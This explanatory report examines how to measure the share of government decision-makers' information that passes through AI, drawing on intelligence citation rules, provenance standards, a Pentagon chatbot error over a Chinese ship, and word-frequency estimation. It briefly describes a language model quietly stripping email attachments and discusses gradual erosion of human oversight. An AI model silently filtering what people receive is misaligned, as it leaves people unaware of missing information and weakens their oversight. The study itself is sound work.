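# Measuring how much of a decision-maker's information passes through AI systems

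## What does it mean for information to pass through AI on its way to a decision?

AI mediates a decision when AI systems handle the decision-maker's information before it reaches them. Ministers, commanders and company heads rarely witness the events they decide about. They rely on briefings, charts and phone calls, for which other people have already collected, selected and summarized the facts. AI systems now do some of this work, but there is no settled way to measure how much.

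Decision-makers relied on others for information long before AI. *AI and expertise*, an article in the CIA's own journal by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence work as delegation. Decision-makers delegate both the gathering of information and the job of making sense of it to an intelligence service. A policymaker cannot sit in on a foreign government's deliberations, so a case officer recruits somebody who can, and satellites photograph enemy missiles that a military planner cannot inspect. Analysts then interpret the material, which their customers have no capacity to do themselves. Most large organisations delegate in a similar way, even though they don't spy. A health minister relies on other people to test the water, as a chief executive does to count the stock.

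The chain starts with a raw observation, which is the first record of an event, such as a laboratory sample, a sensor reading or what a witness saw. It ends in decision inputs, which are the statements, figures, images and documents that reach the decision-maker and bear on the decision. Provenance is the record of where a decision input came from and who or what handled it on the way. AI mediation is any step between raw observation and decision in which an AI system selects, changes, summarises, generates or frames a decision input. An AI system here means software that runs on a model trained from data, such as a language model or an image classifier, so a spreadsheet that adds up a column does not count.

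The definition is deliberately broad. Information has passed through AI if an AI system processed it at any step, however many people handled it before or after. It still counts if an analyst rewrites an AI summary by hand. Passing through AI does not imply damage, since a machine translation can be perfect. Even trivial steps qualify, such as a language model correcting the spelling in a field report, so anyone who wants a sensible count will need a rule about which steps are too slight to include.

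### Five things an AI system can do to information

To **select** is to choose which of the available items reach the decision-maker. Much government use of AI selects information in this way. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office announced that it was moving GAMECHANGER, an AI-supported search engine for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, onto the department's general AI platform (CDAO, 2026). An official who searches there reads what the engine ranks highly and probably little else. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the American signals intelligence agency wants similar help with tasks that now take days or weeks. In *Winning the Innovation Competition* (Hudson Institute, 2026), the transcript of a think-tank event in June, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, describes software that goes through fifty years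 of satellite imagery and points human analysts to the anomalies.

Selection can also happen unintentionally. At the same event, Joe Kochan, who runs a consortium of wireless-technology organisations, complained jokingly that a government office had installed a language model to meet cybersecurity rules and that the model was stripping attachments from emails to Kochan. The senders did not know that the attachments had been removed. Selection is hard to measure because the remaining information doesn't show that anything is missing.

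To **transform** is to change the form of an existing item, for example by translating, transcribing or summarising it, or by turning a doctor's notes into a diagnosis code. In principle, someone can check the result against the original for errors, but in practice the AI is used because nobody has time to read the original. A single step often does two or three of the five things at once. A summary, for example, also selects, because it leaves things out.

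To **generate** is to produce a statement, figure or image that had no earlier version. In Michael's account of reports to Congress, for example, staff choose the relevant papers and load them all into the system, which then writes the draft. An analyst surnamed Allen, speaking to Good Morning America in May 2026, described military AI that can almost write the first draft of an intelligence report for a human analyst to review. Checking a generated draft is harder than checking a translation, because the reviewer has to go back to many sources and identify what the draft should have included but didn't.

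To **recommend** is to propose what the decision-maker should do. A recommendation is also a generated statement, but it deserves its own name because it bears so directly on the decision. Michael said that people draw up the Pentagon's target lists independently of AI, and that AI could then advise when to strike, given the weather and the positions of American and allied forces. In Allen's example, a system works out which aircraft or artillery are in range and recommends which to use. Civilian agencies are trying similar things. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*, mentions a system under development at the Federal Bureau of Prisons that would assess new inmates' potential for misconduct and assign them security levels.

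To **frame** is to choose the question the decision-maker faces, its wording and the alternatives offered. The question "When should we hit this target?" presupposes that somebody will hit it. In Michael's description, people have already decided that, and the AI answers their question. But an AI system could easily set the question instead. If it drafts the options paper for a meeting, it in effect decides what the meeting is about, even if staff check every fact in the paper and find each one correct. Of the five, framing is the hardest to see in a finished document, because it need not change any single sentence.

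### AI in the chain in 2026

Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* covers an April 2026 speech in which the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time in 2025. He said the agency had more than 300 AI projects that year. He also described AI "coworkers" inside the platforms that analysts use, which would triage incoming material, flag trends, help draft key judgments (the main conclusions of an assessment), edit for clarity, and compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards. Ellis expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that the coworkers are due in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years.

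Defense One reports that the CIA used AI to generate a report, while Semafor reports that the AI did so with no human involvement. This difference matters for measurement. A person may still have chosen the topic, picked the sources, approved the text or decided who should get it, and each of those would be a human step in the chain. Neither outlet gives the report's subject or names a reader. The two accounts do establish that an AI-generated intelligence product exists and that the agency wants more AI in its analysts' daily work. Ellis insisted that the AI coworkers will not do the analysts' thinking. That may be true, but an analyst who starts with a drafted key judgment has a different job from one who starts with a blank page. The agency is in a hurry to adopt AI. In *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that the director, John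 Ratcliffe, said a risk-free approach to new technology does not exist and that the CIA cannot wait for one.

The Pentagon's case is bigger and less secret. On 9 December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its workforce access to commercial AI models. CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) names a government edition of Google's Gemini as the first model, and ChatGPT and Grok joined in August 2026. By officials' count, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI before the launch. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) reports that the platform had 1.2 million users by April 2026, and that users had built 100,000 agents in about two weeks.

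Later figures conflict. In June, Michael said that a million and a half people were using AI every day. Eleven days later CDAO gave 1.6 million as the number who had ever used the platform, which suggests that Michael's figure was also a total and that "every day" was a mistake or an exaggeration. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, supports that reading, reporting that in September another senior official, James Mazol, counted 1.7 million people who had used the platform and about half a million who did so nearly every day. A day after Harper's article, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a weekly figure larger than Mazol's total, and both cannot be right unless the officials were counting different things. The officials also assumed different workforce sizes, so Mazol's 1.7 million is a clear majority of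 the 3 million staff that Mazol assumed but just under half of the 3.5 million that Michael assumed.

Counting users more accurately would help only a little, because users are the wrong unit to count. Someone who drafts a job advert on GenAI.mil counts as one user, and so does an officer whose AI-written summary reaches a general. Michael said the platform served the average employee rather than people running operations, and Harper describes its purpose as back-office functions and other tasks. That may change, since Mazol also said the department will put frontier models, the most capable ones available, on its secret and top-secret networks, which carry briefings for commanders.

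The use that most plainly affects other people's decisions is writing reports to Congress. Legislators learn much of what they know about the department from reports it must send them by law. Rogelberg, using figures from the Government Accountability Office, puts the number of these reports at 500 in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020. Michael said that a report that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time now takes five. Jacob Glassman, another Pentagon official, told a conference in April about a short-staffed team with a report due. Glassman told them to use GenAI.mil and do their best, and within about a week they said it was the best report they had written in five years.

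Both stories come from officials whose job includes promoting the platform. Michael's hours sound like round numbers chosen for illustration. Glassman did not identify the report, and the team that called it the best in five years had also produced it. Rogelberg considers the quality of the work unproven, and the department did not answer the magazine's questions. But if the 200 hours are even roughly right, some of the 195 hours saved were presumably hours a person would have spent reading the papers. A member of Congress who receives such reports cannot tell from either account which ones began as AI drafts. Glassman doubts that there will be "cold, hard metrics" even for the efficiency gains, and compares measuring them to measuring what offices gained by replacing typewriters with word processors.

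### Volume, necessity and influence

Someone who says that a government "relies on AI" for its information could mean that much of it passes through AI, that it could not arrive without AI, or that AI is changing what the government decides. People easily confuse these claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The mediation share measures the volume of information that passes through AI. It is the fraction of decision inputs that passed through AI under a stated counting rule. The figure has to come with its rule because some inputs count under one reasonable rule but not another. Examples include a statement that a human adviser copied from an AI summary and a laboratory result that an AI system only moved from one document to another.

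Information can reach a decision-maker only through AI when it has no AI-free path, which is a route from the raw observation to the decision-maker on which no AI system handles the information. Suppose an embassy runs every local newspaper through machine translation, but the ambassador knows the language and also reads the originals. Nearly everything on the ambassador's desk has passed through AI, yet almost nothing would be lost if the translation system failed. In another embassy, human staff supply nineteen of the day's twenty items, and the twentieth is a warning that an AI system picked out of a million intercepted messages. The mediation share there is small, but the one item that matters had no AI-free path that would have delivered it in time.

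An AI system's influence is the difference its involvement makes to the decision. Measuring it requires comparing the decision with the one the same person would have made without the AI, so inspecting the documents is not enough. A flawless AI transcript of a three-hour hearing involves a great deal of mediation but may have no influence, while a one-line recommendation involves little mediation but can have a large influence. Rogelberg reports, from court documents, that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office set up under the second Trump administration, used ChatGPT to flag federally funded diversity initiatives, and that they cancelled a museum's $350,000 grant for new heating and ventilation. A flag contains very little information. To judge whether the staff would have cancelled that grant without it, one would have to know how they treated grants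 that ChatGPT did not flag, or what they did with flags they disagreed with.

Michael's remarks in June mixed claims about influence and volume, as officials often do. Michael suggested that Chinese commanders might use AI to replace the judgment of subordinates they do not trust, whereas the Pentagon uses it to help its own people take in more information while still making their own decisions. That claim is about influence, but the figures Michael offered, users and hours saved, measure volume. They would be the same whether AI was replacing people's judgment or informing it.

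### Why anyone would want a measure

A minister who signs an order has formal authority over the decision. That authority means little if everything the minister knows about the matter came through one kind of AI system, because the minister has no independent grounds for refusing to sign and no way to notice that there was something to refuse. The law can require a human decision without ensuring that the human has any information beyond what the system supplied.

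Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider this kind of worry on a much larger scale. They describe "gradual disempowerment", the possibility that humanity loses its influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, without a sudden takeover by a hostile machine. They distinguish explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, from implicit ones that exist because institutions have needed people to function. They argue that both can weaken as AI replaces human labour and thinking. In a ministry, the explicit control is the signature. The implicit control is the people along the chain, any of whom might notice an odd figure or ring somebody up about it. Replacing one of them with software changes little, but after forty replacements most of these informal checks may be gone, even though the signature is still required.

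Kulveit and colleagues call for technical research and governance aimed at this incremental erosion. Such research needs a quantity to measure every year, because a change too small to notice in any one year becomes visible only through repeated measurements.

One fair objection is that decision-makers have always depended on other people to select and frame information, and human staff also flatter, omit things and make mistakes. A minister who relies entirely on one trusted adviser is in a bad position even without AI. But forty steps that run on the same model may repeat one mistake forty times, whereas forty people make different mistakes and some will challenge each other. How often models repeat mistakes in this way is an empirical question, and using several suppliers might reduce it. Ellis said that the CIA wants a range of vendors, though the stated reason was to keep any single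 company from constraining what the agency does. The objection does show that how much information passes through AI is a separate question from how much it depends on a few people or models. A useful measure should also be able to detect that dependence in an office that uses no AI.

### A boil-water notice

An invented case makes the measures easier to compare. A minister must decide whether to issue a boil-water notice, an instruction to residents to boil tap water before drinking it. Four kinds of observation bear on the decision: laboratory samples, hospital admissions, residents' complaints and an inspector's site visit. The minister has one human adviser, and the ministry runs an AI summariser that writes a single summary of whatever it receives.

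| Observation | Who or what handles it | Where it goes next |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory samples | A technician writes a report | To the adviser, and to the AI summariser |
| Hospital admissions | An AI coder turns the hospital's records into diagnosis codes | To the AI summariser |
| Hospital admissions | The hospital director, who knows about them from the wards | To the adviser, by phone |
| Residents' complaints | An AI classifier sorts them by type | To the AI summariser |
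| Site visit | The inspector reports on it | To the adviser |

The summariser's output goes to the minister and to the adviser, who reads it before writing the minister a memo. The AI summary and the adviser's memo are the minister's only sources of information about the water.

The AI summary and the adviser's memo contain ten statements in total. Six are in the summary, two each about the laboratory results, the hospital admissions and the complaints. The other four are in the memo. The one about the site visit comes from the inspector, the one about the laboratory results comes from the technician's report, and the one about the hospital comes from the director's phone call. The adviser copied the one about the complaints from the AI summary.

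## How far can a briefing's sources be traced?

To count how many of the minister's ten statements passed through AI, someone has to find out where each one came from. Reading the papers closely is not enough, because the adviser's sentence about the complaints looks like the adviser's own work, and only the adviser knows that it came from the AI summary. Tracing depends on the records that people and software make along the way, and many of these omit the AI.

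### Walking back from a statement

A tracer first splits the briefing into statements, each making one claim that could be true or false on its own. For example, "Three of the five samples contained E. coli, up from none last week" becomes two statements. The tracer then links each statement to its source, which may be a document, a phone call or another statement, and records the person or system responsible for each link. Finally, the tracer follows the links from the minister's briefing back to the raw observations and marks every statement that has an AI step anywhere along its links.

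How a clerk splits the text into statements affects the result. Suppose one clerk finds six statements in the AI summary and four in the memo, and a stricter clerk cuts each of the six in half but leaves the memo's four whole. The summary's share of the briefing rises from 60% (6 of 10) to 75% (12 of 16), although the minister has read the same words. Two ministries can compare their figures only if they split text in the same way.

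The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a standard vocabulary for these links in 2013, called PROV. An *entity* in PROV is a thing with a history, such as a laboratory report or a single sentence. An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity, and PROV has separate types for people, organisations and software. A *derivation* links an entity to an earlier one that it builds on. In the water case, the AI summary is an entity, summarising is the activity that produced it, the summariser is a software agent, and the summary derives from the technician's report, among other sources. PROV can also record that one agent acted on behalf of another, so the record can name both the summariser and the office that runs it.

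PROV distinguishes use from derivation. The adviser read the AI summary before writing the memo, so the writing of the memo used the summary, but not every sentence in the memo necessarily derives from it. Someone who traces whole documents would report that all ten of the memo's statements passed through AI, while someone who traces single statements would mark only the sentence that the adviser copied.

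Tracing statements is more precise, but it misses less direct effects. If an alarming line in the summary led the adviser to give the hospital director's phone call more space in the memo, no derivation link would record that.

PROV is only a vocabulary. Somebody still has to fill in the record, and W3C did not design it for measuring AI use.

### Three ways to count the water briefing

Even with a full record, the tracer has to choose a rule for counting statements as having passed through AI. The three illustrative rules below apply ordinary graph-tracing to the invented case, and no standards body has proposed them. The *document rule* counts a statement if AI produced the document in which the minister read it. The *any-step rule* counts it if AI handled it at any point. The *no-path rule* counts it if the observation behind it had no AI-free path to the minister.

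| Statements | Number | Document rule | Any-step rule | No-path rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summary: laboratory | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| AI summary: hospital | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| AI summary: complaints | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Memo: site visit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Memo: laboratory | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Memo: hospital | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Memo: complaints | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **10** | **6** | **7** | **3** |

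The any-step rule counts one more statement than the document rule because it includes the sentence that the adviser copied. The no-path rule gives a much lower figure because it counts a statement only if the underlying observation had no route to the minister through people alone, whichever document the statement is in. News of the laboratory samples and the hospital also reached the minister through people alone, so statements about them don't count. Only the complaints went through an AI classifier every time, so all three statements about them count, including the one in the human memo.

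The document rule suits questions about wording and disclosure. If a law requires the ministry to label papers that AI has written, an auditor wants this count. It also takes the least work to produce. But the adviser could easily manipulate it by retyping the whole summary into the memo. The figure would then fall from six to zero, while the minister's information stayed the same.

The any-step rule is the right one for tracing errors. If the ministry discovers that its summariser has been misplacing decimal points for a month, officials need a list of every statement the summariser processed and every copy of those statements. The rule works less well as a yearly indicator, because the resulting figure tends towards 100% unless the ministry exempts trivial steps such as spelling correction. The ministry should publish any such exemption beside the figure.

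The no-path rule is better for questions about resilience, because it shows what the minister would stop hearing about if the AI systems failed or an attacker corrupted them. Here, that would be the complaints. But the answer depends on how finely one defines an observation. The director can tell the adviser that the wards are filling up with stomach cases, but probably can't give the week's admissions by postcode. If the summary's two hospital statements give exact figures that the phone call did not convey, they have no AI-free path either, and the share rises from 3 of 10 to 5 of 10.

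When records are incomplete and the tracer cannot establish where some statements came from, the result should be a range. If *k* of *n* statements certainly had an AI step behind them and the history of another *u* is unknown, the share with an AI step lies between *k*/*n* and (*k* + *u*)/*n*. If the adviser had kept no notes for the memo, the any-step figure would be between 6 of 10 and 10 of 10. Tracing cannot narrow such a range when nobody recorded the AI use; that requires estimation.

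### What a signature adds

Anyone with access to a log can alter it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, tries to make such alterations detectable. A camera or editing program that follows its standard attaches to each file a *manifest* listing who or what made the file, what edits followed and which earlier files went into it. The manifest can also record that a generative model produced the content. The camera or program then computes a hash, a short code that changes if the file does, and signs everything with a secret key. The recipient's software checks the signature and computes the hash again. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, the recipient knows whose key signed the manifest and that nobody has changed the file since.

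This is useful for a satellite image in a briefing, because a tracer could see that somebody had sharpened the image with an AI tool and could check that nobody had tampered with the record of it.

Ordinary handling can break the chain, however. The manifest normally travels inside the file, so it is lost when someone takes a screenshot or a website strips out metadata to save space. It is also lost when an adviser types a sentence from a signed document into a memo, and much of what ministers read reaches them that way. C2PA also provides for invisible watermarks that let software look up a lost manifest. These help with pictures, but paraphrases and phone calls don't carry them. A missing manifest therefore can't show whether AI was involved.

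A manifest can have a valid signature even if the signer left out a step or signed something false. The tracer can use the signature to identify who is responsible for the manifest, which is useful, but can't use it to confirm what happened.

### What American intelligence analysts have to cite

Endnotes in American intelligence assessments are the closest thing to routine source tracing in government. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, sets the rules for them in Intelligence Community Directive 206 (ICD 206), *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. The current version dates from January 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' index of public directives, *Intelligence Community Directives*.

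Analysts must add a numbered endnote whenever the text names a source, or whenever a particular judgment, estimate or level of confidence depends on one. The endnote identifies the originator and the date, and gives enough detail for a reader with the right clearance to find the document. ODNI also strongly encourages a short statement on the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole. In PROV's terms, analysts record derivations for individual judgments, which is the level of detail someone tracing the sources needs.

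Even so, an AI system can be missing from the record when an analyst follows the rules exactly. ODNI tells analysts to cite the "most original source" that presents the information in a usable form. An analyst might ask a language model to summarise forty embassy cables, follow one line of the summary to the fourteenth cable, confirm the fact there and cite that cable. This is good practice because it gives the reader the cable itself instead of a paraphrase. But the endnote doesn't show that the model selected that cable from the forty, so a mediation share calculated from the endnotes would count the judgment as free of AI.

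However, the rule's full wording requires the source to be "in a form appropriate for use in analysis", and a recorded phone call in a language the analyst cannot understand arguably isn't. The analyst may then cite a translation, and if a machine produced it, the endnotes will include an AI product. So the rule is more likely to hide AI that selects sources than AI that transforms them.

Analysts can also append a list of references after the endnotes, for background or further reading. ODNI forbids them to do so solely to show the overall scope of their research, presumably to keep the lists short, since the directive elsewhere warns against exhaustive ones. So the analyst may not append the other thirty-nine cables just to show what the model had to choose from, and without them a reader cannot judge the choice. ODNI does accept an appended reference that notes the use of an "analytic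 technique", and an agency could treat an AI search as one, but nothing requires it to.

The directive applies only to types of product that each agency nominates for a central list, so an email or a spoken briefing may well fall outside it. In a crisis, an agency may send out a product without its sources and reissue it with them up to 30 days later. Agencies remove the sourcing from public versions, so outside researchers cannot make these counts.

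Under a 2015 ODNI provision, if an analyst cites a source that might disappear, such as the transcript of a chat session, the agency generally has to keep a record of it for at least a year. ODNI was probably thinking of chats between people, but the wording fits a chatbot session equally well. The requirement applies only if the analyst cites the session.

### The 2024 rules on citing AI

On 2 December 2024, ODNI issued Intelligence Community Standard (ICS) 206-01, which addresses AI directly. The standard sets out how to cite public information, commercial data and open-source intelligence, which analysts derive entirely from the first two. It replaced a 2017 version that was not public. Federal News Network reported that the new standard covers the citation of classification models as well as generative AI. Bob Wilkinson, a retired Army intelligence officer who trains open-source analysts,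 told the outlet that it also applies to all-source analysis, which combines open and secret material.

Pangea Research, which quotes the standard at length in a guide for practitioners, explains that analysts have to describe an AI tool in enough detail for a reader to judge what it contributed and how far to trust it. For a language model, they have to give the version, prompt and settings, because the same model can answer differently when a request is reworded. For a system that recognises objects in images, they have to describe the training data and give the accuracy rate and the confidence threshold they chose. Keeping the prompt is particularly valuable because the record then includes the question as well as the answer.

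The standard also says that when a data provider is not the original source, the citation should include who created or owns the data, where it is hosted and what the provider changed. This works against the habit that ICD 206 encourages. An analyst who follows the rule keeps the intermediary in the record, which helps anyone tracing the briefing's sources.

The standard's reach is uncertain in two respects. ODNI wrote it for open and commercial information, and whether it covers a government-built model that summarises intercepted messages is open to interpretation. The standard also treats an AI tool as a source, according to Pangea Research. That works when an analyst relies on something the tool produced, but less well when the tool ranked the search results or drafted a paragraph that the analyst then checked against the documents, because the analyst can reasonably conclude that the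 documents are the sources.

The required detail also varies with the product. A full assessment needs citations that describe the quality of each source, a curated product such as a daily media summary needs only to identify its sources, and internal research files need no formal citations. The lighter requirement for media summaries is awkward for measuring AI mediation, because a ranking algorithm could matter most in these summaries, which are almost entirely the result of selection.

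The record also becomes less complete over time. MeriTalk noted that agencies may keep outside material for a different period from their own products, which they often keep permanently. According to Pangea Research, a fast-changing source that shaped the conclusions must be kept for at least one year. Someone reviewing an old assessment in 2030 may find the judgment and the endnote but not the AI output behind them.

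### Counting citations by machine

Endnotes are much more useful for measurement when software can read them. ODNI's *Source Citations* describes an XML format (text with machine-readable labels) for such endnotes. The format lets the agencies that collect intelligence see how, and how often, analysts use their material, and makes it easier to trace that material to the judgments based on it. An office with a few years of this data could find out what share of its assessments cite satellite images, or how many rely on a single source. If analysts cite their AI tools, the office could also count the assessments that cite them and see which tools are named.

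The latest public release of the format is labeled May 2022, which is a practical problem because it predates the rules on citing AI by two and a half years. The agencies may have a newer version that ODNI has not published.

The larger difficulty is interpreting a count of AI citations. Suppose an agency issues 1,000 assessments in a year and 50 cite an AI tool. At least 5% used AI, but the true figure could be 10% or 90%, because analysts usually don't cite AI that helped them find or word something. If the count doubled the next year, analysts might be using more AI, or they might have been trained to cite it. It would be hard to tell which without an independent check on how often analysts comply with citation rules.

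### Keeping the AI's first draft

An organisation can keep what the AI produced instead of asking people to describe what it did. If the AI's first draft is saved with the final version, anyone can compare the two and see which sentences a person changed.

Police reports are the clearest case. As Jon Peha explains in the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* (2026), a police report is often the only written record of an arrest or a car crash. It can influence whether someone faces charges. Officers rely on it when they testify months or years later, insurers use it to assess liability, and it contributes to the crime statistics behind policy decisions. Some American departments have bought software that drafts the reports, and some officers use public AI tools on their own.

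At least one law, California's Senate Bill 524, signed in October 2025, requires police departments to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as they keep the official report. The report must disclose the use of AI, and the department must log who used it and which video or audio recordings went into the draft. In PROV's terms, the log records the agent and the entities used, so a California police report written with AI should be easier to trace than most ministerial briefings.

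Without such a law, drafts may be deleted by default. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported in July 2025 that Draft One, Axon's report-writing tool for police, did not store its original drafts. The United States has more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies, and Peha notes that each has to decide for itself how to use AI. Even in California, a department has no draft to keep if an officer pastes notes into a public chatbot without telling anyone.

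Comparing a surviving draft with the final report shows where the words came from, but not how much attention anyone paid to them. If the two match word for word, the officer may have checked every line of the draft and agreed, or may not have read it.

### The report on a Chinese ship

The September 2026 CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an incident from that spring, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report circulated across the American military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program, and the military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). Officials then examined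 the report more closely and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One of CNN's four anonymous sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which also draws on CNN, reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command used AI twice in preparing a report. The analyst first gave a chatbot intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI to format the findings as a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Commanders are used to trusting reports in that format, and nobody discovered how the analyst had made this one until shortly before the planned boarding.

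A provenance record attached to the report would have led to that discovery sooner. An officer could have traced the sentence about nuclear components back to the AI formatting step, and from there to the chatbot's answer. If the manifest did not mention nuclear parts, the officer could also have seen that the claim first appeared in the chatbot's output. This would have taken minutes and could have been done before any aircraft took off.

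The record would not have shown that the claim was false, because the diagram would have had the same inputs and the same two AI steps if the chatbot had identified the cargo correctly. Somebody still had to compare the answer with the evidence. The record also would not have explained the mistake, because it would have listed the chatbot's inputs but not which of them led to the error. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

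The existing rules might not have produced such a record. It is unclear whether ICD 206 covered this type of report. If it did, the crisis exception could have let the analyst supply the sources up to 30 days later, long after the boarding. An analyst who cited the most original sources might also have listed the manifest and the intercepts but left out the chatbot, which would have made the report look even sounder. Under ODNI's rules, a reader who looks up a cited source should be able to see why it is relevant, or else the text must explain it. A staff officer might therefore have noticed the problem, but only by pulling the manifest. The 2024 standard would have required the analyst to name the chatbot, at least for the open-source part of the work. As Schuler notes, CNN found no single standard across the military and the intelligence agencies for verifying what AI produces, even though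 the Pentagon's principles require its AI to be traceable.

The incident also shows a weakness in the no-path rule. The document rule and the any-step rule would both mark the claim about the cargo, but under the no-path rule the answer depends on whether an unused route counts. An officer could have read the manifest without any AI, but apparently nobody did until the last moment. To be useful in a case like this, the rule should count only routes that delivered information before the decision.

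Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes their demand that tradecraft standards keep AI-generated errors out of every intelligence product that agencies distribute. Tracing alone cannot meet that demand, because it shows where AI was used, not where it made errors. The senators name the Pacific branch as the report's distributor in their letter, but according to Ynet, the branch supplied the information and an analyst at Special Operations Command sent the report out. Even a basic provenance record would show which account is right.

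The senators also want an investigation of an American strike on Minab, in Iran. They cite public reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data in that strike. A trace is better suited to that kind of failure, because ICD 206 already requires a date in every endnote, and a reader can notice that a map is years old without knowing anything else about the target.

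## How can AI use be estimated when nobody recorded it?

Tracing AI use requires a record, and nobody keeps one for most official documents. The alternative is to estimate AI use from the documents themselves, software usage data, or surveys. These estimates are rougher than figures from a good log, and each method misses some kinds of AI mediation entirely.

### Why the records are missing

ICS 206-01 sets out how American intelligence analysts should cite the AI tools they rely on. An adviser in an ordinary ministry may have no such rule, and people often don't mention AI use when they don't have to. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports an audit of 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025, in which a detector flagged 9.1% as wholly or partly AI-written. In a manual check of 100 flagged articles, only five disclosed any AI use. Some of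 the other 95 may be false alarms, but all of them could be only if the detector were very inaccurate.

People have a reason not to disclose that they used AI. The same paper cites a Pew survey in which 56% of respondents said they would trust an article less if AI had written it. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments, with more than 5,000 participants in total, which consistently found that people trusted those who admitted using AI less than those who did not. Students' trust in a professor who admitted grading with AI was 16% lower, and clients' trust in a graphic designer who admitted using it was 20% lower. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use, so admitting it is safer for anyone who expects to be caught. But an adviser whose minister cannot check probably doesn't expect to be caught. A minister who has known the adviser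 for years might also react more kindly than the participants did.

Other people do not know they have anything to disclose, because email programs, search engines and word processors have gained AI features through routine updates. An official who reads the AI-generated summary at the top of a long email thread may not think of that as using AI.

Official registers could fill some of the gap, but they list AI systems without recording how people used them. Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries. Only 42 of more than 200 federal bodies appear in the register. Some of the others may have no AI to report, but a reader cannot tell which. About 86% of the listed systems are for government employees, so many of them presumably handle information that someone then uses to make a decision.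 One is an alert service that summarises large volumes of data in real time for the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister.

The entries cover details such as a system's developer, status, capabilities and intended results, but rarely explain how staff learn to use a system or check its output. The border agency's Fuzzy Search uses 28 banks of personal data to flag high-risk travellers and goods, and its entry has almost nothing on how officers review the flags. Chinook, a tool that the immigration department has used to process visa and permit applications, is not listed under that name despite widespread public concern about it, though it may be listed under another. Das and colleagues studied the register and not the systems, so they cannot estimate how much AI use is missing from it. Even a complete register would not show what share of a deputy minister's reading had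 passed through any of the 409 systems.

The American inventories have larger gaps. Atkinson and O'Bryan note in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) that the reporting rules exempt the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and that audits have found other agencies' inventories incomplete or inaccurate.

### Estimating from word frequencies

Language models overuse certain words. After ChatGPT came out, "meticulous" became about 35 times as common in peer reviews for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and "commendable" about ten times as common. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) uses shifts like these to estimate how much of the text came from AI.

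They started with reviews that people had written before ChatGPT existed, and had a language model write reviews of papers under the instructions that the human reviewers had received. For each adjective, they calculated the share of human sentences that contain it and the share of AI sentences that do. From these shares they could give any new sentence *x* two probabilities: *P*(*x*), how likely a human is to produce its particular set of adjectives, and *Q*(*x*), how likely the model is. Each is a product, over all the adjectives on the list, of the chance that the adjective appears (if it does) or stays away (if it doesn't). If a fraction *α* of all the sentences comes from AI, the probability of meeting sentence *x* is

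(1 − *α*)*P*(*x*) + *α**Q*(*x*).

The estimate is the value of *α* that makes the whole collection of sentences most probable.

An invented example with a single word shows how the estimate works. Suppose "meticulous" appears in 1 of every 1,000 sentences that officials write and in 30 of every 1,000 that a model writes. In a ministry's 1,000 memos of 20 sentences each, the word appears in 80 of the 20,000 sentences, or 4 per 1,000. If *α* is the share of sentences written by AI, then (1 − *α*) + 30*α* = 4, so *α* is about 10%. Chance might typically move the count of 80 by about nine in either direction, and the estimate by about 1.5 percentage points.

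The same word is nearly useless for judging whether the model wrote a particular memo. A memo written entirely by the model has a 54% chance of not containing "meticulous", and about one human memo in fifty contains it. Over a thousand memos, this random variation largely averages out, and the model's share can be estimated without deciding which memos it wrote. Using many adjectives instead of one makes the estimate steadier.

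Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures of human and AI reviews in known proportions, up to 25% AI. Its estimates came within 2.4 percentage points of the truth, while the best of the rival detectors, which judge text piece by piece, was off by up to 11.2 points. In real reviews from four conferences, they estimated an AI share of between 6.5% and 16.9%. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) applies the method to scientific papers and reports an error below 3.5%.

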